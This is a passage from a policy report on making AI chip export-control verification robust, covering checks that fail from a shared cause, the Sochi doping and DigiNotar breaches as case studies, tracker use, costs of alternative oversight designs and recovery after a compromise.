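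With $q$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 10%, shared causes contribute 2% and three separate failures contribute $0.18^3$, or 0.6%. The total is 2.6%, more than three times the 0.8% for independent checks. A fourth check lowers the total only to about 2.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%. Keeping three checks and halving $\beta$ to 5% would give 1.7%. A regime with money for one improvement should therefore look for a shared cause of failure it can remove before it buys another check.

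Engineers usually estimate $\beta$ from records of accidents and equipment faults. Such records understate the danger from an opponent, who deliberately looks for the part the checks share. Suppose a smuggler could bribe either three clerks, one for each check, or the single supervisor who reviews all their alarms. Bribing the clerks would cost $900,000 at the earlier illustrative price of $300,000 each, with a 49% chance that at least one of them reported him. Bribing the supervisor would cost $300,000, with a 20% chance of a report. If half of such attempts on a supervisor succeed, the chance that all three checks fail is about 51%, compared with the 2.6% estimated from accident records.

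### Mapping what the checks share

To find shared parts, the regime's designers can list what each check needs in order to work, including data, keys, people and permissions. They then ask who supplies each of these, and who supplies the supplier. Any name that appears more than once deserves attention. For a simple version of chip tracking, the list might look like this:

| Check | Source of its data | Who judges an alarm | Whose cooperation it needs |
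|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Manufacturer's serial numbers and sales records | BIS | Buyers and sellers |
| Location check | Manufacturer's keys | BIS | Data centre and its network provider |
| Inspection | Serial numbers from the registry | BIS | Data centre and host state |
| Power records | Electricity supplier | BIS | Host state |

Three of the four checks depend on the manufacturer. If chips were left out of its production records, all three checks would miss them, and their results would still match. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about international agreements: inspections and location checks both depend on a secure supply chain. A regime can check Nvidia's records against a second set of data, collected from the contract manufacturer and the companies that build the servers. For example, Gigabyte's own serial numbers were enough to trace the rack found in Shanghai to its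 first buyer.

BIS judges every alarm, so a corrupt supervisor there could suppress evidence from all four checks. An honest but overloaded supervisor might overlook the same evidence. A government shutdown or a budget cut would also slow all four checks at once. Sending a copy of each alarm to an office outside BIS would reduce this danger at little cost, if someone there has time to read it.

The host state admits the inspectors, and it may also control the customs records, the network provider and the electricity supplier. Whether this matters depends on the opponent. A smuggling ring in Malaysia would have trouble corrupting the power company, so power bills are good independent evidence against it. If the Malaysian government were hiding the chips, the bills would be much weaker evidence. The designers therefore need a separate map of which checks could fail together for each kind of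 opponent.

People outside the regime should draw these maps, because its staff may have stopped noticing what they depend on. The work would take five people three months, or roughly 2,000 hours, and they would have to repeat some of it when suppliers changed. A smuggler could use the finished maps to work out whom to bribe, so very few people should have copies.

### The Sochi laboratory

The best-documented case of a state attacking several safeguards together comes from sport. Laboratories test Olympic athletes' urine for banned drugs. Each sample is divided between an A bottle, used for the first test, and a B bottle with a tamper-evident cap, used to confirm the result. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, international observers were also present in the laboratory. According to *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016), an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA),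 Russian officials got past all of these safeguards.

The Moscow laboratory used a simpler method. Whenever a first test was positive, it sent the athlete's name to the deputy sports minister, who replied "save" or "quarantine". If he replied "save", the staff recorded a negative result in their own database and in WADA's. This went on from at least late 2011 until August 2015, but the method was too risky to use when foreigners were present.

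Before the Sochi Olympics, selected athletes collected clean urine, and the FSB, Russia's security service, stored it in a building beside the laboratory. After giving samples during the Games, these athletes photographed the numbers on their bottles, and a sports official passed the numbers to Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director. The official also somehow learned beforehand who would be tested, which gave the frozen urine time to thaw naturally, as The Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* explains.

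Around midnight, the head of sample reception passed both bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. An FSB officer with a sewer engineer's pass took the B bottles away and brought them back open within about two hours. Rodchenkov's team replaced the urine, adding salt or water to match the density written on the athlete's form, and put the bottles back before morning. The B bottle was supposed to be a check on the A bottle, but the same people could reach both on the same night, so a third bottle stored with them would not have helped.

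In December 2014, WADA announced that it would collect the samples stored in Moscow. The laboratory destroyed about 8,000 of its 10,000 samples. It had to keep the most recent ones, including incriminating samples from 37 athletes, so the FSB came at night and opened the bottles. Three of these samples later turned out to contain somebody else's DNA.

Rodchenkov revealed the Sochi scheme to the New York Times in May 2016. He had helped to run the fraud, so his word alone was weak evidence, and McLaren had only 57 days to test it. An expert examined 11 B bottles chosen at random from a suspect group and found scratches from a tool inside every cap. A London laboratory found that 6 of 40 samples contained more salt than a healthy person can produce. These findings strongly support Rodchenkov's account, although McLaren interviewed nobody living in Russia and never learned exactly how the FSB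 removed the caps. McLaren also concluded that the Moscow laboratory's staff had no choice about taking part, which is a reminder that threats can work without bribes. His *The independent person 2nd report* (2016) described an "institutional conspiracy" across summer and winter sports.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that Russian military intelligence officers were preparing to hack the anti-doping agencies within days of McLaren's first report. When fake emails did not get them the access they wanted, two officers travelled to Rio de Janeiro and attacked the wifi networks that anti-doping officials used. They allegedly captured an Olympic official's password for WADA's database. Under the name Fancy Bears' Hack Team, the group published private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes and contacted about 186 reporters.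 Some files showed that athletes had permission to take an otherwise banned medicine, which made lawful treatment look like doping. The hackers had also altered some documents.

These charges remain unproven. The accused include all four officers whom Dutch intelligence later stopped outside the chemical-weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Two of them had made the trip to Rio. The four officers' equipment had also connected to the network of a hotel in Kuala Lumpur, the sort of place where chip inspectors would stay.

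The last part of the campaign concerned the Moscow laboratory's database. In September 2018, WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that WADA would receive an authentic copy. Russian authorities had kept WADA out of the laboratory since 2016 by calling it a "crime scene", according to Panja (2019). WADA obtained the data in January 2019, but it did not match a 2015 copy that a whistleblower had already given WADA.

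WADA's compliance committee, as reported in Infobae's *WADA Compliance Review Committee recommends series of strong consequences for RUSADA non-compliance* (2019), found that hundreds of apparent positive results had disappeared. Somebody had made many of the changes in the weeks before the handover, backdated the files to 2015 and deleted the commands used to do it. Somebody had also planted messages to suggest that Rodchenkov and two colleagues had extorted money from athletes. The News Courier's *Doping report obtained by AP shows depths of Russia cover-up* adds that the forgers searched 11,227 messages and deleted 25 damaging ones. Those 25 showed the head of sample reception taking part in the swaps, according to The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). By then, he was a witness for the Russian side and denied any conspiracy.

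The Russian Investigative Committee blamed Rodchenkov and unidentified accomplices for altering the data, citing connections from American and German internet addresses. Their account would not easily explain changes made just before the handover, when the sports ministry or the investigators themselves controlled the laboratory. WADA's committee could not establish who gave the orders. The tampering was detected but still partly succeeded. It made 145 of 298 athletes' cases impossible to investigate, according to TASS's report *WADA: Moscow Lab's data manipulations concealed information of 145 Russian athletes*.

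The reforms shifted some power away from host countries. WADA adopted a formal procedure for punishing national agencies. Disputes go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, whose rulings bind other sports bodies. WADA's compliance committee proposed barring Russia's flag and officials from major events for four years, and in December 2020 the court confirmed Russia's breach but halved the ban to two years. A new International Testing Agency took over drug testing at the Olympics. Britain's anti-doping agency, UKAD, worked closely with the Russian agency while it was suspended. WADA's later audits found the Russian agency effective, so the committee did not ask for outsiders to run it.

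### What carries over to chips

Sochi is most like chip tracking when the host government is the opponent. Russia could order the laboratory director, the courier and the security service to cooperate, as a government breaking an AI agreement could order its data centres, customs officers and police. The evidence that exposed Russia was beyond its reach: a witness abroad, bottles stored in Switzerland and an old copy of the database. WADA was lucky to have that copy, but a chip regime could protect itself in advance by storing dated copies of the registry and the raw results of location checks in another country.

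The comparison is weaker for ordinary smuggling, because Malaysia has no national programme to send chips to China. Missing servers also have to stay hidden for longer. The urine swap was over by morning and the incriminating urine was gone, but an inspector may still find an empty rack a month later. A working chip, unlike a urine sample, can also sign a message to prove its identity.

Anti-doping laboratories have an advantage over chip inspectors because they can store samples and retest them with better methods. In 2016, eight Russian athletes tested positive when laboratories retested samples from the 2012 London Olympics. Chip inspectors can't keep an empty rack as evidence, so a later investigation would depend on their photographs, signed test results and notes.

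### Sagan's warning about adding more guards

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned against adding more people after a failure, which officials are often tempted to do. The United States was then adding guards at nuclear sites in response to the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less safe.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding protection can make a system less safe. First, an extra component can cause a fault that destroys the whole system, as when a fire in an additional engine brings down an aircraft. An extra guard could similarly be the terrorists' accomplice. Second, people may work less carefully when they think a colleague will catch what they miss, which Sagan calls social shirking. Third, people who feel safer may take enough extra risks to outweigh the added protection.

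People who review alarms might shirk if they expect colleagues to catch what they miss. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of wrongly closed alarms. If three reviewers each catch only 40% because they rely on the other two, together they catch $1-0.6^3$, or 78%. The regime would be paying three salaries for slightly worse results. Reviewers should therefore record their decisions before they see anyone else's, and supervisors should measure each person's accuracy separately.

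Overconfidence could affect export policy too. IAPS and CAIS Action Fund hope location checks will let the US government approve more exports. Suppose better tracking halves the share of diversions that go undetected, but the government responds by tripling exports to risky buyers. If those buyers divert the same share of chips as before, undetected diversions rise by half.

Matthew Bunn, Sagan's co-author on insider threats, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards affect one another's performance and added that hiring in a hurry can weaken background checks. But he argued that larger forces have enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor among 20 guards does much less harm than one among five.

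Bunn also showed how much Sagan's result depends on the numbers Sagan assumed. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force does best with two guards, at 84%, and becomes useless with six. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards reach about 92% and the force never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness quickly approaches 100%. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn recommended testing them with mock attacks designed by teams independent of the guards.

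*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Common failures made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking aggravated them. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common failure. However, the simulation assumed that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew, and this assumption accounts for much of the result. Ghaffarzadegan also cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

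Bunn makes the stronger case on whether BIS should hire more export control officers. It clearly needs more than 11, and a larger pool is harder to bribe. But Sagan makes the stronger case on how to hire them. If the 40 new officers abroad all report to the same overworked supervisor, there will be more inspections, but the findings will not be judged any more independently.

### The price in secrecy

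Every additional check also needs people who know something worth stealing. If each of $n$ people has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.99^n.$$

That is 18% for 20 people and 63% for 100. The 1% is illustrative, but at half that rate the chance for 100 people would still be 39%.

Dividing the information limits the damage from a leak, as with the registry's separate databases. If the 100 people work in five groups and each group sees a fifth of the sites, one leak exposes only that fifth. But no group can then see a pattern across several groups' sites, such as one owner whose servers keep going missing in different countries. A small team has to see the combined results, and that team needs the closest supervision.

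### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Officials chose shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025) says the trackers were typically in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers. Some were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller. American investigators have used such devices for decades, but their use for chips is fairly new.

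A tracker relies on very little that the other checks rely on. It doesn't use the chip's keys, the manufacturer's records or an inspector's visa, and it works during the weeks when the chips have no power. It can also end BIS's monopoly on judging alarms. If the FBI receives the signal directly, a corrupt BIS analyst cannot delete it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* lists BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants in the tracking, although Reuters could not establish which agencies took part.

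Suppose investigators put trackers in 2% of a smuggling ring's shipments and the ring sends 50. The chance that at least one shipment contains a tracker is 64%. If the smugglers find half of the devices, the chance that at least one remains undetected falls to 39%. Repacking is also a serious problem, because a tracker in a discarded box shows only where the box went. The logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China. Trackers are therefore better for opening an investigation than for proving where a chip is.

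Government trackers could seriously damage foreign customers' trust in chip and server companies. Reuters published its report about two weeks after China's regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking in the H20. Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of the government's devices. Both statements could be true even if the government put a tracker in the packaging. But a foreign customer who finds one may still wonder what else is in the server, and may blame the company that sold it.

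The government probably doesn't need to keep the whole practice secret, since it can deter smugglers without revealing which shipments it tracks. It could announce that it sometimes tracks suspicious shipments, promise never to put a device inside a server, and publish how many shipments it tracks each year. Reason magazine says that investigators need either the company's consent or a warrant, so a judge would often review the case. Access to the list of tracked shipments should be limited to perhaps five people.

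Covert trackers would be much harder to defend under an international agreement. A government that discovered one in its equipment could allege spying, as Iraq did against UNSCOM. The parties would do better to agree openly on sealed trackers for shipments between declared sites, and let each side examine a random sample of the devices.

### Three designs

The simplest design gives BIS all the records and alarms, and relies on one manufacturer for the data and keys. It resembles CSET's proposal for a single body to track every chip, if BIS were that body.

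In a separated design, three different organisations run the registry, the landmark servers and the inspections, one each. An outside auditor receives the raw results from all three at the same time as BIS does. The factory counts proposed for the registry stop the manufacturer, acting alone, from leaving chips out.

The third design involves several states. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. In the comparison below, three states each have their own agency, inspectors, location servers and source of data about the chips.

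| Design | What the opponent must control to hide a diversion | Chance of that | Yearly cost per chip | Time to confirm an alarm | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agency and one manufacturer | Either of them | 19% | $22 | 1 day | 18% (20 people) |
| Separated operators and an outside auditor | All three operators, or BIS and the auditor | 1.1% | $29 | 3 days | 39% (50 people) |
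| Three states with independent channels | The agency or data source in every state | 0.7% | $69 | 1 month | 63% (100 people) |

These figures are illustrative and assume a million chips and a 10% chance, independent for each organisation, that the opponent controls it. The costs use the earlier figures of $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers and $10,000 for an inspection, and add $150,000 for each member of staff. The separated design needs about 35 more staff than the single agency, and also needs back-checks. Splitting its landmark servers among three companies would add $25 per chip.

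Separating the operators gives by far the best return. For $7 more per chip, it reduces the opponent's chance of success from 19% to about 1%. Bringing in three states costs another $40, takes much longer and barely reduces that chance further.

Involving several states helps because one of the governments may be the opponent. A government that runs the separated design can remove its protection by ordering both its agency and its auditor to keep quiet. With three states, that government would still have to defeat the other two, and on these assumptions it has a 3.6% chance of doing so. The separated design is therefore the better choice for American export controls, but an international agreement needs the more expensive three-state design.

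If all three states rely on the same manufacturer for serial numbers and keys, the opponent's chance of success rises from 0.7% to about 10%, because corrupting that manufacturer defeats all three. At least one state should therefore use evidence that does not come from the manufacturer, such as its own count at the factory gate. Using three states can also limit the damage from a leak. A leak from the single agency could reveal every site, while each of the three states could hold full details only for the sites it inspects. The states would then be unable to check one another's findings immediately.

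Three states will sometimes disagree about a site, so they need a rule for how many alarms justify a response. One state's alarm should be enough to send an inspector, but a public accusation should require two. If each state's channel independently misses 20% of diversions and raises a false alarm at about 5% of honest sites a year, acting on any one alarm would miss 0.8% of diversions but put 14% of honest sites under suspicion each year. Requiring two alarms would put only 0.7% under suspicion but miss 10.4% of diversions.

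## Responding when part of the system is compromised

The separated design involves five organisations: three operators, BIS and an outside auditor. If the opponent has an independent 10% chance of controlling each one, it has a 1.1% chance of being able to hide a diversion but a 41% chance of controlling at least one. Control of one may do little harm at first, but it gives the opponent time to look for another. The monitors therefore need ways to find a corrupted part, take it out of service and recheck what it handled.

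### How the monitors would find out

Planted discrepancies can reveal a dishonest inspector. But putting a mislabelled server in a rack, as suggested earlier, requires the owner's help, and an owner who works with smugglers would warn the inspector. Supervisors could instead add a fictitious crated server to the inspector's list. An honest inspector would report it missing, while one bribed to confirm the whole list might tick it off. An owner with a good inventory could still spot the fictitious server, so supervisors should vary the method. They could also test the location check by registering a chip in Kuala Lumpur, running it in Tokyo, and seeing whether an alarm follows and whether a clerk closes it.

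Suppose 84 of the 840 yearly visits for a million chips include a planted error, and honest inspectors miss 10% of these errors. If all inspectors were honest, they would miss about eight a year. If a fifth of them hid every discrepancy, misses would rise to about 24, which is a clear warning. Identifying the corrupt inspectors would take longer, because each member of a pool of 50 would meet fewer than two planted errors a year on average. An inspector who missed one error would have a 71% chance of being corrupt if a fifth of the pool were corrupt, but a 9% chance if only 1% were. A miss should therefore lead to more tests of that inspector rather than dismissal.

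Disagreement between checks is another warning. If the location check confirms every chip at a site whose power use has collapsed, either most of the chips are idle or someone is forging their replies. The majority of checks can be wrong, because two checks that share a source can be wrong together. Perfect agreement can be suspicious too. If honest errors normally make two checks disagree at 2% of sites and the disagreements suddenly stop, someone may be copying results from one check to the other.

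Nvidia plans to check chip locations with software and inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar. BIS should receive the raw results of both checks. Otherwise, Nvidia alone will decide how to interpret any conflict between them.

With an owner's permission, an independent test team could carry out the complete attack from the first section's example, combining forged replies with a bribe offered to the clerk. The monitors would learn how quickly they noticed the attack and roughly what it cost. The newest public text of the Chip Security Act, offered in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating chip security mechanisms on a large scale. Exercises would give the department much better figures for that estimate than guesswork.

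Exercises are too rare to measure the detection rate precisely. If the monitors caught all six test attacks in a year, the true rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. They would have to catch 59 in a row to show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence. Exercises also give real smugglers an excuse, since someone caught with 20 servers could claim to be on the test team. The outside reviewer who holds the sealed list of planted errors should also hold a description of each exercise, so that investigators can check such a claim.

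Colleagues may notice corruption before any test detects it. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward informants. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. That is too slow if the report concerns a BIS official who can keep closing queries in the meantime. The bill also excludes federal employees from rewards when they act within the scope of their duties, so an analyst who exposed a corrupt colleague might receive nothing.

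### Who should declare a compromise

The manager of a check has good reasons to keep quiet about its failure, since announcing it could end her career and she may be the person the opponent bribed. The power to declare a compromise should therefore belong to someone who runs none of the checks but sees the raw results of all of them, such as the outside auditor in the separated design. Nvidia's new heads of compliance and security would be poorly suited to this role for the company's location service because they report to the chief executive.

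A false declaration could shut down a working check, so this power also needs a limit. Acting alone, the auditor could suspend a person, key or service for 72 hours. Extending the suspension would require two of three people to agree: the auditor, the Commerce Department's inspector general and an official from another agency. The opponent would need to control two of them to force or block an extension. If it had an independent 5% chance of controlling each, it would have a 0.7% chance of controlling at least two. Some events should trigger a suspension without debate, such as finding a copy of a signing key outside its secure hardware.

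### The DigiNotar breach

The Dutch company DigiNotar, whose false certificates led to the public logs described earlier, delayed its response to a break-in for weeks. Frantzen's *DigiNotar audit* reports that intruders may have entered its systems on 6 June 2011 and that the company noticed on 19 June. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July, and investigators eventually found 531. Somebody used one to impersonate Google to users in Iran, affecting about 298,000 internet addresses.

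According to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on the evening of 29 August, only after the Dutch government's computer emergency team had alerted it. By then, DigiNotar had known about the break-in for ten weeks.

DigiNotar could easily revoke one fraudulent certificate, but it had no complete record of the others. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the only remedy was for browsers to stop trusting every certificate the company had issued. These included the genuine certificates of many Dutch government websites, and eWEEK warned that blocking them would cut users off from those sites.

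The government was therefore reluctant to let the block take effect. On 3 September it said it could not guarantee the security of its own websites, which millions of people used, but officials did not tell people to avoid them (Sterling, 2011, *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed*). Microsoft was preparing an update that would block all of DigiNotar's certificates. Forstrom (2011), a Microsoft director, wrote that the company would delay it in the Netherlands for a week at the government's "explicit request", to give time to replace certificates. Dutch customers could install the update themselves, but those who did not would stay exposed to forged DigiNotar certificates for longer than Windows users elsewhere.

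The request was defensible, because an immediate block would have disrupted public services and the known attack had targeted people in Iran. It was still risky because, as Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) notes, nobody could rule out false government certificates. The government changed suppliers for that reason. Frantzen reports that the authorities also suggested leniency for people who filed their taxes late because of the disruption. DigiNotar went bankrupt that month.

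The dilemma would have been worse with a bigger company. ENISA points out that Comodo, which suffered a similar attack in March 2011, had about a quarter of the world market, and suggests that such companies may be too large to fail. Nvidia would be in the same position in chip tracking. If one key certified all its chips, revoking that key would leave the monitors unable to verify any of them. If each batch of 10,000 chips had its own certifying key, one stolen key would affect only 1% of a million chips, but the manufacturer would have 100 keys to guard. A government with a second supplier ready would also have less reason to ask for a delay.

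### The response, step by step

Investigators should first copy the logs, messages, camera footage and raw location replies to a place the suspect cannot reach, before he learns of the investigation and destroys them, as the Moscow anti-doping laboratory destroyed its samples. They may want to watch the suspect for weeks to find out who is paying him, but chips could leave during that time. The people who declare a compromise should therefore limit this surveillance, perhaps to three days.

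The regime should then suspend the suspect's authority everywhere at once, disabling his accounts, passes and keys, and any accounts he created for others. He may be innocent, so his pay should continue. Someone else must take over his work the same day. At DigiNotar, an operational director acting for the Dutch state took charge on 3 September, according to Fox-IT.

How long it takes to replace keys depends on which ones the opponent has. A landmark server could get a new key within a day, but a new firmware signing key would require an update to every chip. Chips must not accept a new key merely because the old one has signed it, since the thief could then install a key of his own. The manufacturer should therefore keep a separate recovery key offline, under threshold approval. If someone has copied the chips' own keys, a remote reply no longer proves that it came from the chip itself,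 so an inspector has to visit and watch each chip create a new key.

To rebuild the registry, staff should start from the last version that matches all the independent log copies, then check later entries against outside evidence. A complete log greatly reduces this work because staff could recheck only the entries the suspect handled. Browsers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates because nobody could list the false ones. If the suspect approved 2,000 registry entries and each takes two hours to recheck, the work would take 25 people a month.

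If an inspector is compromised, other inspectors should revisit the sites he cleared, starting with those that hold the most chips. They should also visit some sites at random, in case he had accomplices.

Host governments, and owners whose keys or addresses the opponent may have, need a private warning within a day or so, unless they are suspects themselves. Such a plan usually puts informing governments and owners last, but these warnings can't wait until then. A public statement can wait until the suspect has lost his access, and should make clear what investigators don't yet know. Early reports put DigiNotar's false certificates at "several dozen", but within days the count had passed 500, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

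### What happens to the chips while a check is down

A check fails open if chips can keep running and shipping when it stops working. It fails closed if they must stop.

If the system fails open, allowing shipments to continue while the landmark servers are down, smugglers have a reason to attack the servers just before a shipment. Web browsers had a similar weakness in 2011. Fox-IT found that on 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid, which effectively revoked all the remaining false certificates. But many browsers at the time accepted a certificate if they could not reach that server, so anyone intercepting a connection could get around the change by blocking the request.

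Failing closed lets an attacker halt lawful computing. If chips stopped whenever a location check failed, an attacker could stop all of them by flooding the landmark servers with junk traffic. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping a million chips for a week would cost their owners $336 million. A hostile government might prefer causing that disruption to smuggling a few thousand chips.

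Between these extremes, the regime could let installed chips keep running but hold new shipments and transfers. Suppose 10,000 chips a week are due to ship or change hands. A one-week hold would delay them by half a week on average and cost about $1.7 million, one two-hundredth of the cost of stopping the installed chips. The industry has some experience with halting shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the November rule, though it was responding to new law rather than a broken check.

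A hold on transfers doesn't stop a smuggler from trucking installed chips away while nobody can ping them. The monitors need substitute checks that become stricter as the outage continues, for example:

| Length of outage | Installed chips | Shipments and transfers | Substitute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | Keep running | Held for new buyers and risky destinations | Power records |
| 4 to 30 days | Keep running | Held unless an inspector has tested and sealed the servers | Cameras at the exits of large sites |
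| More than 30 days | Keep running | As above | Visits to every high-risk site |

The first three days would give smugglers a small opportunity, but holding every shipment whenever a cable broke would soon turn honest customers against the regime. If only one site stops responding while nearby sites respond normally, the fault is more likely to be at the site, and an inspector should go there without waiting for the general limits.

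### What the Chip Security Act says about disabling chips

Huizenga's text of the act, dated 28 June 2026, keeps the clause discussed in the section on location checks, so it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence would stop or restrict a chip outside an approved area.) The act would therefore leave installed chips running when a check fails. According to CAIS Action Fund, a chip with ping-based verification would work normally even after someone had moved it.

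The clause still falls short of a ban on kill switches, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. But Congress seems to have become more cautious about disabling chips. In a marked-up version from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a passage about studying ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips appears to be marked for deletion. The June text doesn't mention such a study.

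The June text also doesn't specify whether exports must stop while a tracking mechanism is broken. The committee's March version would have required companies to tell BIS about a failed check, but under the June text the final rule "may include" that duty. If it does, it must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A long repair period would amount to failing open, and without a duty to report, BIS might not know the check was down. Since the text lets requirements vary by region and company, the department could allow three days in risky places and longer elsewhere. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little before lawmakers cleared it for the defence package, but the final wording could still differ on these points.

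### How long recovery takes

After replacing the corrupted part, the monitors still have to find out whether chips left while it was corrupt. Inspections at the normal rate, which comes from Grunewald's estimate, have a 39% chance each month of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip. If inspectors make $m$ times the normal number of visits for $t$ months, the chance of detection is

$$D=1-0.61^{mt}.$$

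At the normal rate, $D$ reaches 95% after about six months. Doubling the visits cuts that to about three months. The monthly chance of detection rises from 39% to 63%, rather than doubling to 78%, because some of the extra visits would only detect a diversion that another visit had already detected.

The following figures are for a million chips, assuming 147 visits a year per inspector, as estimated for BIS's officers, and an illustrative cost of $150,000 a year for each extra inspector.

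| Inspection rate | Visits a month | Time to reach 95% | Extra inspectors | Yearly cost of keeping them ready |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 70 | 6 months | 0 | $0 |
| Double | 140 | 3 months | 6 | $0.9 million |
| Six times | 420 | 1 month | 29 | $4.4 million |

A reserve large enough to double the rate costs 90 cents per chip per year, which seems worthwhile even for ordinary export controls. A reserve large enough for a one-month recovery makes more sense for an international agreement.

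Progress toward 95% starts only when trustworthy people and keys are back in place. If that takes two months, doubling the inspection rate shortens the whole recovery from eight months to five. Replacing keys faster may therefore be worth as much as adding inspectors.

The monitors can recover much sooner if they know which sites to recheck. The six-month estimate applies when any site might be affected, such as after a certifying key is stolen. If the suspect is a part-time inspector who made 20 visits a year, the monitors need to revisit only 20 sites for each year of suspected corruption. At the illustrative price of $10,000 per visit, those 20 visits would cost about $200,000.

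Reserve inspectors could do back-checks and help with exercises, and postpone some of that work in an emergency. But supervisors will be tempted to use them for routine inspections, and once the normal detection rate depends on them, they are no longer a reserve. The regime could instead pay each of its 50 part-time auditors a retainer of, say, $10,000 a year to be available to double their visits when needed, from five to about ten in three months. This would cost $500,000 a year, though the auditors' other employers might not release them at short notice.

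Corruption among the inspectors would reduce inspection capacity just when the regime needed more of it. If the regime had to suspend a fifth of its inspectors and double the total number of visits, each remaining inspector would have to make two and a half times as many visits as usual. At least part of the reserve should therefore come from a different organisation with its own managers.
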